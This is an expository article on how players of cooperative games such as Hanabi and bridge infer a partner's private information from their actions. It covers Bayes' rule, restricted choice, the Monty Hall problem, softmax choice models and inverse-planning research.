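# Inferring a Partner's Private Information from Their Actions in Cooperative Games

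## Cooperative games in which players hold private information

In a cooperative game with private information, all players want the same result, but each knows something that at least one other does not. They usually cannot freely share this information, so a good player also learns from what the others do. The standard example is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5.

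*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial intelligence, describes a typical turn. On her turn, Ann sees that another player, Ben, holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The red 1 would start the red stack, but the yellow 1 is worthless because the yellow stack already has its 1. Ann may point out all of Ben's cards of one rank or all of one colour. If she pointed out the 1s, Ben would have to guess which to play, so she points to his only red card and says that it is red.

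Ben has not been told the card's rank. But Ann could have given a hint about a third player's playable blue 1 instead, and had little reason to mention a red card of no immediate use, so Ben can infer that the red card is playable. Ben may even infer something about the rest of the hand, because naming the colour rather than the rank would make sense if one of Ben's other cards were a 1 that cannot be played.

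### The rules for two players

The deck has 50 cards. Each of the five colours has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. Each player holds five cards, facing the partner. On a turn a player either plays a card, discards one or gives a hint:

- A played card joins the stack of its colour if it is the next one that the stack needs. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.
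- A discard gives the team back one of its eight hint tokens, if it has spent any.
- A hint costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches, and at least one card has to match.

That makes 20 kinds of action: five cards to play, five to discard, five colours and five ranks to name. After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a new one. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has had one more turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the top score is 25.

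Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Much of the earlier research counted the cards on the stacks instead, and this choice can change the result of a comparison. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) found that people with AI partners scored 3.5 points below pairs of rule-based programs under the published rules, but about the same when the cards were counted.

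Bard and colleagues put the maximum number of hints in a game at 29. The team starts with eight tokens and can earn four more by completing stacks (the fifth complete stack ends the game). The rest have to come from discards, and a team that is to reach 25 can make at most 17 of these, because ten of the 50 cards are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out and at least 23 of the other 40 must go onto the stacks. Even though one hint can apply to several cards, 29 hints are too few to state the colour and rank of every card the team needs, so each hint has to convey more than its literal content.

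### The formal model

Researchers model these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, which uses Hanabi to test how well AI agents play with human-like partners. At each time step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which in Hanabi comprises both hands, the rest of the deck, the stacks, the discards and the tokens. Each player $i$ sees only part of the state, through an observation $o_t^i$, and takes an action $a_t^i$. In Hanabi the observation consists of the partner's hand and everything visible on the table. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the players' actions. In turn-based games, every player except the active one takes an empty action.

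What a player has seen and done so far is that player's action-observation history:

$$\tau_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, o_1^i, \dots, a_{t-1}^i, o_t^i)$$

A policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau_t^i)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history the player may have. The players' policies together form the joint policy $\pi$. All players receive the same reward $r_{t+1}$, in Hanabi a point for each card that reaches a stack, and they look for the joint policy with the highest expected total:

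$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H \mid \pi \,\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the game, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

A player's policy takes only that player's own history as input, so Ann cannot act on what only Ben has seen. To infer Ben's private information from his actions, she must be able to observe those actions. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) makes this explicit in its model by including the last action of the player who moved in each observation.

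Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can exist, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. For a single agent with an incomplete view, the problem is PSPACE-complete and most likely takes only exponential time. Hanabi belongs to the special case in which the players' combined observations determine the state, but that case is just as hard for three or more agents.

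A signal has no value by itself. How Ben should respond to "red" depends on all the other situations in which Ann would have said "red". Bard and colleagues point out that a learning program that changes one action at a time and measures the effect on the score can misjudge the change, because the new action may be a good signal that the partner does not yet understand.

### Grounded information and convention

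Suppose Ann tells Ben that a certain card is green. The rules of the game guarantee that the card is green, whoever gives the hint and for whatever reason. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which supplies the example, calls this grounded information. Now suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable. Ben then also learns from the hint that the card is playable, but this follows only from Ann's reason for giving the hint, not from the rules. A convention is a shared practice that gives an action a meaning beyond its grounded information.

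To separate grounded information from what follows only from the player's reasons for choosing a hint, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* asking what the hint would reveal if the player had acted at random. The hinted card would still be green, and the cards the hint passed over would still not be green, so this negative information is grounded too. But it would no longer follow that the hinted card is playable. The test is very nearly exact, though Fukushima and colleagues note that even a random choice among the legal hints reveals a little more about the hand, because a hint must match at least one card and so the number of legal hints depends on the hand.

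A player can sometimes infer a fact from an action that carries no grounded information about it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), a study in the logic of knowledge, describes a three-player Hanabi position in which player a tells player c about a 2. The hint is not about player b's cards, but b knows from a's strategy that a would have told b if b had no 1, so b concludes that b holds a 1. In Tiny Hanabi, a toy game in which each of two players receives one card and the second player sees the first one's move, the moves have no literal content. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a solution in which the first player picks action A with card 2 and action C with card 1. A partner who does not share this code cannot infer the card from the action. Action B is the safe choice because it earns 8 points without a code, as long as the second player responds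 sensibly.

Players do not always need a prior agreement to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners, in their first game, point out playable cards and confidently play cards they know only in part, because they assume their partner is trying to help. Experienced players write such interpretations down as conventions and add more, such as the finesse, a hint that makes sense only if another player holds a particular card. Once a convention is in place, players can also learn from the absence of a signal, since a player who does not give it is probably not in the situation that calls for it.

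Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 425 two-player games between people on the website hanab.live. For each of 9,017 plays, they computed the probability that the card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. This probability averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. If the players had no outside source of information such as chat, the difference shows that their partners' choices conveyed something beyond their literal content. It does not measure how much they conveyed, and it does not prove that the players used a convention, since a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a difference. The sample also does not represent casual players, because the site's regulars learn and combine conventions that their community publishes.

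Foerster and colleagues estimated that a program that learned its own conventions got roughly 40% of its information about the hidden cards from those conventions, and the rest from hints and card counting. Hu and colleagues trained agents to treat every past action as if a random player had chosen it, and these agents still averaged 20.92 points. Agents can therefore earn most of the points in Hanabi through grounded information and good planning. The strongest programs, which do read their partners' choices, score almost four points more.

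### Self-play, cross-play and the choice of Hanabi as a test

The strongest programs learn by self-play, in which one training process controls all the players, and the agents then play with the partners they trained with. They can settle on any convention that works, however odd. In cross-play, a researcher pairs agents from separate training runs, whose conventions may not match. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tried this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with agents trained by Hu and Foerster's method. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without a chance to agree on conventions first.

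Bard and colleagues argued for studying Hanabi in large part because of this dependence on the partner. In chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that finds any equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone) has a guarantee against every opponent. In Hanabi, how well a policy does depends on the teammates' policies, and a team can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. For example, a team in which nobody signals and nobody looks for signals can stay that way, because no player gains by changing alone. Many earlier experiments on communication gave players a separate channel for messages, but in Hanabi every message is also a move and uses up a turn. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a test of language models, adds that a purely cooperative game leaves out the deception of poker or Werewolf, which makes a failure to understand the partner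 easier to identify.

Researchers also had practical reasons to use Hanabi. It came with free software that ran a turn in about a tenth of a millisecond, and in 2019 it was plainly unsolved. With three or more players, hand-written programs beat the learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested, and mixed teams of learning agents scored little above zero. Self-play scores have since come close to their limit. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 24.654 points for two players and a perfect score of 25 in 77.5% of games, although some shuffles make 25 impossible. Researchers still use Hanabi mainly to study play with unfamiliar partners.

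### Belief and Bayes' rule

Public information is what all players observe and know that all observe: the stacks, the discards, the tokens, and all hints and other actions so far. A private state consists of facts that one player observes and at least one other does not. In Hanabi, unlike most card games, players see each other's cards but not their own, so Ann's private state is Ben's hand. Ann's actions therefore give Ben evidence about the cards he is trying to identify.

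A belief is a probability distribution over the facts that a player cannot see. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi)$$

where $\tau$ is the full course of the game, hidden cards included, and $\tau^i$ is the part of it that player $i$ has seen. The policy $\pi$ belongs in the formula. Two players with identical histories should hold different beliefs if their partners followed different policies, and without some assumption about the policy a history does not fix a belief at all. Neither does it fix how good any next move is.

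Bayes' rule describes how the belief changes when the partner acts. It multiplies the previous probability of each possible hidden state by the likelihood, which is the probability that the partner would have taken this action if that state were the true one, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Ann would have been equally likely to name red whatever else was true of Ben's cards, the likelihood is the same for every hand that fits the hint, and Ben learns only the grounded information.

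## Comparing an action with what other hidden states would have produced

Let $x$ be the partner's private state and $u$ the action that the partner takes. The probability that both occur is the probability of the state times the probability of the action in that state. It is also the probability of the action times the probability of the state given the action:

$$P(x, u) = P(x)\,P(u \mid x) = P(u)\,P(x \mid u)$$

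Dividing by $P(u)$, which is the total probability of the action over all states, gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(u \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

The denominator is the same for every $x$, so people often shorten the rule to $P(x \mid u) \propto P(u \mid x)\,P(x)$. All of these probabilities depend on what the observer knew before the action, which the formula leaves out.

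The likelihood $P(u \mid x)$ comes from the partner's policy. Hu and Foerster apply that policy to the history the partner would have seen in each possible course of the game. In Hanabi, for each hand he could be holding, Ben estimates how likely Ann would have been to act as she did if she had seen that hand.

For any two states, the rule gives

$$\frac{P(x_1 \mid u)}{P(x_2 \mid u)} = \frac{P(u \mid x_1)}{P(u \mid x_2)} \times \frac{P(x_1)}{P(x_2)}$$

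so only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. Say Ann gives an odd hint, one that she would give 2% of the time if Ben's newest card is playable and 1% of the time if it is not. The odds that the card is playable double, exactly as they would if the figures were 100% and 50%. If both figures were 1%, the hint would be even more surprising, but Ben would learn nothing from it about that card.

Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, calls this principle the law of likelihood, which says that evidence more likely under one hypothesis than another raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Wilcox also warns against confusing a likelihood with the probability of the hypothesis. Ann may be certain to name red if Ben's card is a red 1, but if she would also name red for a red 5, her hint does not make a red 1 certain.

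The belief after one action becomes the starting belief for the next, so the likelihoods multiply over the game. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019) applies this to Skat, a German card game in which one player competes against a team of two. The program weighs each possible deal by multiplying the probabilities of all the other players' actions so far, given that deal. It treats partners and opponents alike. The program's own past actions don't affect the comparison, because it chose them without knowing the true deal. Even perfect knowledge of the other players' policies would often leave several deals possible, since different deals can lead to the same actions.

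### The update as a filter

With a deterministic policy $\pi$, the partner takes exactly one action in each state, so every likelihood is either 1 or 0:

$$P(x \mid u) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = u]\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} \mathbf{1}[\pi(x') = u]\,P(x')}$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the policy picks $u$ in state $x$, and 0 otherwise. The update therefore rules out each state in which the partner would have acted differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

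Suppose Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red. Ben sees no other red cards, so it could be any of ten: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. From the hint and the card count alone, he gives it a 30% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 5. Now suppose Ben knows that Ann names the colour of a lone red card only if it is a 1, which he can play, or a 5, which he must not throw away. This rules out the 2s, 3s and 4s, and the probabilities become 75% and 25%. A 1 is still three times as likely as a 5, because Ann would have given the same hint for both.

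The Hanabi program that Facebook AI (2019) describes goes through every hand it could be holding and checks whether its partner, seeing that hand, would have taken the observed action. Osawa, in *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, tried the same idea in simpler programs. A program that simulated the other player's point of view to work out its own cards scored higher than one that reasoned without this simulation.

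Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB used the filter for bidding, the auction before play in which players also describe their hands to their partners. According to *GIB* (2011), the program dealt the unseen cards at random, within limits set by the auction, and kept only the deals in which its own bidding rules would have produced the actual bids. This took a second or two, but testing every card played the same way would have taken too long, so for the play GIB adjusted the probabilities of individual cards instead.

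If the observer is wrong about the partner's policy, the filter can delete the true state, and no later evidence will bring it back. If the filter deletes every state, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no belief. If the partner sometimes acts at random, no state's likelihood is exactly zero, so an action can make a state less likely but can't delete it.

### Restricted choice and the Monty Hall problem

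In a well-known bridge example, the inference depends on how a player chooses between two equally good cards. Two pairs of partners compete to win tricks. In each trick, every player plays one card in turn, following the suit of the first card if they can, and the highest card of that suit usually wins. The queen and jack of a suit are equals for a player who holds both, because no card ranks between them.

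Suppose a player's partner plays the queen. From everything else, the player knows that the partner held either the queen alone in that suit or the queen and the jack, and that these were equally likely beforehand. With the queen alone, the partner had to play it. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner plays the queen when holding both. Then

$$P(\text{queen alone} \mid \text{queen}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

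| What the partner does with both cards | $q$ | Chance that the queen was alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one at random | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always plays the lower | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays the higher | 1 | 1/2 |

A method Wilcox recommends makes the 2/3 easier to see. If there are 40 such deals, 20 with each holding, the partner plays the queen in all 20 deals with the queen alone and in 10 of the deals with both cards. The queen was alone in 20 of those 30 deals.

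If the partner always plays the higher card, they play the queen whichever holding they have, so seeing it gives no information about the holding. The queen identifies the holding only if the partner's choice depends on it, as it does when they always play the lower card.

Bridge players call the general rule the principle of restricted choice. When a player plays a card that they might have chosen from among equals, it becomes more likely that they had no choice. The principle is a verbal statement of the likelihood ratio, but it depends on the player's habits and is false for a partner who always plays the higher of equal cards.

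Players usually apply the principle to opponents. In a standard case, the player trying to win the contract is missing the king, queen, 3 and 2 of spades. The left-hand opponent has played the 3 and the 2, and the right-hand opponent has played the king. The right-hand opponent started with either the king alone or the king and queen. Before play, these two layouts had probabilities of 6.22% and 6.78%. But an opponent who holds both cards and picks between them at random plays the king only half the time, which cuts the 6.78% to 3.39%. The chance that the king was alone is therefore 6.22 / (6.22 + 3.39), or about 65%.

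The opponent can defeat this inference by playing the king from king and queen about 92% of the time, because the two layouts are then equally likely when the king appears. But when such an opponent plays the queen, the chance that it was alone is about 92%. Experts therefore advise a defender with nothing to signal to play equal cards equally often. A partner usually wants to reveal the holding, and the other partner can identify it if the habit is always to play the lower card. The opponents see the card too, and can draw the same conclusion if they know the habit.

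The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other doors to show a goat, and he picks at random if both hide goats. He opens door 3. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis (2026) solve the Monty Hall problem by asking how likely the host was to open door 3 for each possible location of the car. If the car is behind door 1, the likelihood is 1/2, because he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If it is behind door 2, the likelihood is 1, and if it is behind door 3, it is 0. The three locations were equally likely at first, so their updated probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and the contestant should switch. The car behind door 2 corresponds to holding the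 queen alone, which forces the play, and the car behind door 1 corresponds to holding both the queen and jack.

ACBL District 13, a regional body of the American Contract Bridge League, explains the connection to bridge players by counting 300 games. Whichever door the host opens, he opens it in 150 of the games. He had no choice of door in 100 of these and a choice in the other 50.

The habits in the table also have counterparts in the host's behavior. Fallis and Lewis imagine a lazy host who opens door 2 only when he must, because its latch is stiff. He would open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so those two remain equally likely when he does. If he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3.

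A different host might pick one of the two remaining doors at random, at the risk of revealing the car. If the contestant has chosen door 1 and this host happens to show a goat behind door 3, the likelihood of his action is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so switching makes no difference. Because he picks at random, his action carries only the grounded information that the car is not behind door 3. The ordinary host's action reveals the same fact, and anything else the contestant learns from it comes from how that host chooses which door to open.

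Fallis and Lewis object to a popular argument that ignores how probable the host's action was in each state. According to this argument, the contestant learns nothing about door 1 because the host could not open it, so door 1 keeps its probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3 moves to door 2. This result is right for the ordinary host, but the same argument gives the wrong result for the random host, who could not open door 1 either.

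### Learning from an action not taken

A player can also learn from a partner who passes over a move that looks good. Suppose Ben has a new card that no hint has touched, and from the cards in view he gives it a 30% chance of being playable. Ann has hint tokens to spend. Ben knows her habits well enough to fill in this table, with invented numbers:

| Ben's new card | Ann points it out | Ann gives another hint | Ann discards |
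|---|---|---|---|
| Playable | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Not playable | 0% | 60% | 40% |

If Ben learns only that Ann did not point out the card, the likelihoods are 20% if it is playable and 100% if it is not. The probability that it is playable falls from 30% to about 8%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.08$$

But Ben also sees what Ann did instead. If she gave another hint, the likelihoods are 15% if the card is playable and 60% if it isn't, so the probability that it is playable is just under 10%. If she discarded, the likelihoods are 5% and 40%, and the probability is about 5%. A discard is stronger evidence because Ann hardly ever discards when she could point out a playable card. Ben needs no separate rule for the missing hint and can apply the usual update to the action Ann took. That update already accounts for the missing hint, because Ann would probably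 have given it if the card had been playable, leaving little probability for her other actions.

Adding up the probabilities of several actions is still the right method when the observer cannot tell which one the partner chose. Rebstock and colleagues met this problem in Skat, where two players raise the bidding until one of them passes. The player who passes reveals the highest bid they were willing to make. The other player's limit stays hidden because they did not have to bid any higher. For that player, the program adds up the probabilities of all the limits that would have led to the same bids.

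How much Ben learns from not getting a hint depends on whether Ann could have given it and would have wanted to. If she had no hint tokens left, she could not have pointed out the card whether or not it was playable, so Ben learns nothing. If she had something more urgent to do and would have pointed out a playable card only 10% of the time, the chance of her not pointing it out is 90% if the card is playable and 100% if it isn't, so the probability that it is playable falls only from 30% to 28%.

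### Comparing actions and comparing states

Each row of Ben's table shows how likely Ann is to take each possible action given a particular card. The percentages in a row add up to 100% because Ann must take one of those actions. After seeing her action, Ben reads down its column to compare how likely it was under each possible card. The ratio of these percentages determines how his belief changes, and they need not add up to any particular total.

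Ben has to work out both rows before he can read down the column. To find the likelihood of a discard if the card is playable, he has to consider what else Ann could have done in that situation and how good each alternative would have looked to her. He then does the same for a card that is not playable.

An alternative that a player did not choose can change what their action means. In the example from Bard and colleagues, Ben could infer that his red card was playable because Ann had passed over another player's playable blue 1 to give him the hint. Without the blue 1, she might have named red only because she had no better move, so the same hint would be weaker evidence that his card was playable.

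Ben cannot conclude from one row alone that his card is playable. Naming red may be Ann's best move if the card is playable, but it might also be her best move if it is not. If a move is best in every state, Ben cannot use it to tell which state is the true one.

*GIB* contains a small error of this kind. The program plays a card, and the next player, West, does not play the king of spades. According to the analysis, not playing the king would be a mistake in 80% of the cases where West holds it. Ginsberg concludes that the odds are 4 to 1 that West does not have the king. But that ratio compares the chances that West plays the king (80%) and does not play it (20%) when holding it. Bayes' rule requires comparing the chance that West does not play the king in each of the two states. That chance is 100% without the king and, if West always avoids the mistake, 20% with it, so the ratio is 5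 to 1. If West was as likely as not to hold the king beforehand, the probability that West has it is now 1/6, not 1/5. The error is small here but grows as the player becomes less likely to make the key move. If West would play the king only half the time, the mistaken comparison gives even odds and no update, while the correct ratio is 2 to 1.

### What "counterfactual" means here

A counterfactual action is what the partner would have done if the private state had been different. Foerster and colleagues use the term for the actions that a player's rule for the current turn assigns to private observations other than the actual one. In their model, the next belief depends on the whole rule, including these counterfactual actions.

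The bridge example shows why. A partner who holds only the queen plays it under any of the three habits. But the probability that the other partner should assign to a lone queen is 1/2, 2/3 or 1, depending on what the first partner would have played with both the queen and jack.

The players may need to work through cases that one of them knows to be false. In the version of Facebook AI's program where two players both search for better moves, Alice can see that Bob does not hold a red 5, but Bob may still think he does and act accordingly. To interpret his next action, Alice has to work out how he would have reasoned about hands she can see he does not have.

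This is a weaker sense of "counterfactual" than the one common in the study of causation, where the question is often about a particular case: given everything that did happen, what would have happened if one thing had been different? Suppose the partner holds the queen but not the jack and plays the queen, and would have tossed a coin to choose between the two cards if they had held both. Nobody can say whether the partner would have played the queen from both cards, because nobody tossed the coin. Bayes' rule requires only the probability that they would have, which is 1/2. If the partner had tossed the coin before looking at their cards, the question would have a definite answer, but the other player, who did not see the coin, would still use 1/2 and reach the same belief.

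The likelihoods can therefore come from records of what players did in many different deals, without explaining what caused any one decision. Rebstock and colleagues got theirs from neural networks trained on games between people. But the records have to come from situations that match what the observer knows. For example, if Ben knows that Ann has no hint tokens left, he needs to know how often she discards in that situation, not over the whole game.

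In an example from Hu and Foerster, a truck slows down as it approaches an intersection, and the driver behind infers that there is probably an obstacle ahead. To infer this, the driver needs to know how often trucks slow down there when there is an obstacle and when there isn't, but not whether this particular truck would have kept its speed on a clear road.

The term "counterfactual" is used differently in counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique for learning to play poker. Rebstock and colleagues mention that the technique produced superhuman poker programs but had not proved useful in trick-taking games. During training, the program calculates how much more it would have earned with a different action in the same position, and it shifts its policy towards actions that would have earned more. A player interpreting a partner's action instead compares how probable that same action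 would be under different hidden states.

Foerster and colleagues use the word in a related sense for a training method, which they tried on a small game with two players and two cards. The method reinforces both the action that a player took and the actions that the player's rule would have given for the other card. This helped a little, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the beliefs, which already accounted for those unused actions.

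## Predicting what the partner would have done

Ben needs a model of how Ann chooses, because the rules of Hanabi don't specify how likely she was to name red for each hand he could be holding. He can assume that she usually picks good moves, or consider what he would have done in her position. If they both follow the same written rules for choosing moves, he can infer which facts would have led to her action. He can also learn from records of how people played in similar positions.

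### Assuming that the partner usually picks good moves

Let $Q(x,u)$ be the total reward that the team can expect if the private state is $x$ and the partner takes action $u$. A perfectly rational partner would always take the action with the highest $Q$. Real partners make mistakes, so researchers often use a formula that makes better actions more likely but not certain:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(x,u))}{\sum_{u'} \exp(\beta Q(x,u'))}$$

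This is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model of choice. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the partner picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the partner chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Within a state, one action is $\exp(\beta d)$ times as likely as another whose value is lower by $d$. Only these differences affect the probabilities, so a state doesn't become more likely just because all its actions have high values. $\beta$ also depends on the unit of reward. If the players counted in half points, every $Q$ would double, and $\beta$ would have to be halved to keep the probabilities the same.

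Suppose Ben gives his red card a 30% chance of being playable, and Ann can either name red or discard. If the card is playable, naming red is worth 1 point more than discarding. If it isn't, naming red is worth half a point less. Ann names red. With $\beta = 0.5$, she would do so with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, if the card is playable, and $1/(1+e^{0.25})$, or 44%, if it isn't. Ben's new probability is

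$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.62}{0.3 \times 0.62 + 0.7 \times 0.44} \approx 0.38$$

| $\beta$ | Ann names red if the card is playable | Ann names red if it is not | Ben's probability that it is playable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 44% | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% | 85% |

Ben therefore learns almost nothing or a great deal from the same hint, depending on how careful he thinks Ann is. If he assumes a $\beta$ of 5 when hers is really 0.5, he will be 85% sure that a card is playable, although the probability is 38%.

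Because this model allows for mistakes, Ben can't rule out the true hand. But the model doesn't account for habits. It gives equally good actions equal probability, so in the bridge example it puts the chance of playing the queen from queen and jack at 1/2, even for a partner who always plays the lower card.

$Q$ is also hard to specify in Hanabi, because the value of a hint depends on how Ben interprets it, which is what he was trying to work out. This problem doesn't arise if the partner is just walking somewhere, because the value of a step doesn't depend on how an onlooker interprets it.

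*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed that people understand each other's actions through this kind of reasoning. Planning means working out what someone should do given what they want and believe. The observer works backward from what they do to infer those wants and beliefs.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared such a model with people's judgments. In their first experiment, people watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected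 to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

The model reaches such conclusions by combining four probabilities. For a single action $u$, it computes

$$P(b_0, b_1, d, v, s \mid u) \propto P(u \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid v, b_0)\; P(v \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s)$$

The rightmost term is the starting probability of the student's initial belief $b_0$, desires $d$ and situation $s$. The term to its left is the probability of seeing $v$ in that situation, which depends on the line of sight. The student then updates the belief to $b_1$ and acts on it, and the softmax formula gives the probability of the action. Each step slightly lowers the student's utility, so a detour is evidence that the student hoped to find something.

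In 73 scenarios, sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. The second experiment was closer to Hanabi because its 176 participants had to infer facts that only the walker could see. They saw the walker's path but not the three food carts, A, B and C, in the north, west and east. They knew that the walker liked A best and C least, and that A and B might be closed.

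Suppose the walker looks at the north cart, then the west one, and returns to the north to eat. If A had been open in the north, the walker would have eaten there at once. If A had not been in the west either, the walker would have gone on to the east. So A is in the west and closed, B is in the north, and C is in the east. Most participants drew this conclusion, and the model gave the same result.

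Baker and colleagues also tested simpler models. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

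The movement cues matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did, but did much worse on the other two questions. The best-fitting $\beta$ was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so a value fitted to one task can't be assumed to suit another. The researchers left out five scenarios in which no rational student would have walked as the animation showed, so the fit provides little evidence about how people interpret irrational behavior.

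A good fit in these experiments means that the model's output matches onlookers' judgments, not that those judgments are right. The researchers designed the paths themselves, so there was no real walker whose thoughts they could check the ratings against. Baker and colleagues accept that people may assume others are rational when they are not.

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, therefore tested how well models of this family predicted real behavior. People steered a figure through six mazes, sometimes with full information and sometimes uncertain about the destination or the path, and each model predicted their next moves. A full model that considered all the possible mental states at once took a great deal of computation and was not always accurate. Using one simpler model at a time, and switching only when it no longer explained the behavior, took less computation and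 predicted better.

### Asking what one would have done oneself

For each hand he could be holding, Ben can work out which move he would make in Ann's place, even if he can't say what her moves are worth. He needs only his own policy and a reconstruction of what she could see and what she knew about her own cards.

Osawa's Hanabi program follows a short list of rules: play a card that is certainly playable, otherwise discard one that is certainly useless, otherwise give the partner a hint about a playable card, and so on. If the partner has no playable card, the program tries to learn more about its own hand. It goes back to the position before the partner's last move and, for each hand it could be holding, uses its own rules to work out what the partner would have done. It then rules out the hands for which that move differs from the one the partner made.

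The program then counts how often each possible identity for a card appears in the remaining hands. If the most common identity appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next, the program treats the card as identified. Osawa chose 2.5 because it gave the highest scores in trial runs. In the earlier example of a lone red card, where a 1 was three times as likely as a 5, the program would treat the card as a 1, even though there was still a 25% chance that it was a 5.

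Osawa ran 100 two-player games with each version of the program. The version without the simulation averaged 14.53 points and the version with it averaged 15.85. Random play scored 2.20, and a program that could see both hands scored 24.6. The gain of 1.3 points came from interpreting only the partner's most recent move. Conditions were favorable, because the partner was a program with the same basic rules.

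Osawa, Kawagoe and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, later paired a similar program with human partners. In one case they describe, the program learns from not getting a hint. It knows that one of its cards is green, the green stack has reached 1, and the partner discards instead of giving a hint. The partner would have pointed out a green 2 as playable or another green 1 as useless, so the program rules out both. A green 3 remains possible. A green 4 or 5 should remain possible too, so the program may still have no clear best guess.

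Twelve students who had never played Hanabi took part. The program made 5.6 estimates per game on average, and 63% of them were correct. Its plays of the estimated cards succeeded at the same rate. One would expect these errors if beginners don't choose hints by the program's rules.

In the 17 games in which at least half of those plays succeeded, the program averaged 19.76 points, compared with 17.70 for a version that made no estimates. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison is biased in the program's favor because games in which the plays succeed tend to have higher scores anyway.

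Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to infer hidden goals, with a neural network in place of the rules. In one of their games, two players move around a grid with four coins in each of three colors. Each player secretly receives one of the colors. If the pair collects $a$ coins of the first player's color, $b$ of the second player's and $c$ of the third color, both players earn

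$$a^2 + b^2 - c^2$$

A player therefore gains by picking up coins of the partner's color, but only the partner's movements reveal which color that is.

Each player's network takes as input the board, the player's own goal and a guess at the partner's goal. To interpret a move, the player runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the guess so that the network gives the partner's actual move a higher probability. It makes ten adjustments after each move and then acts on the goal that looks most likely.

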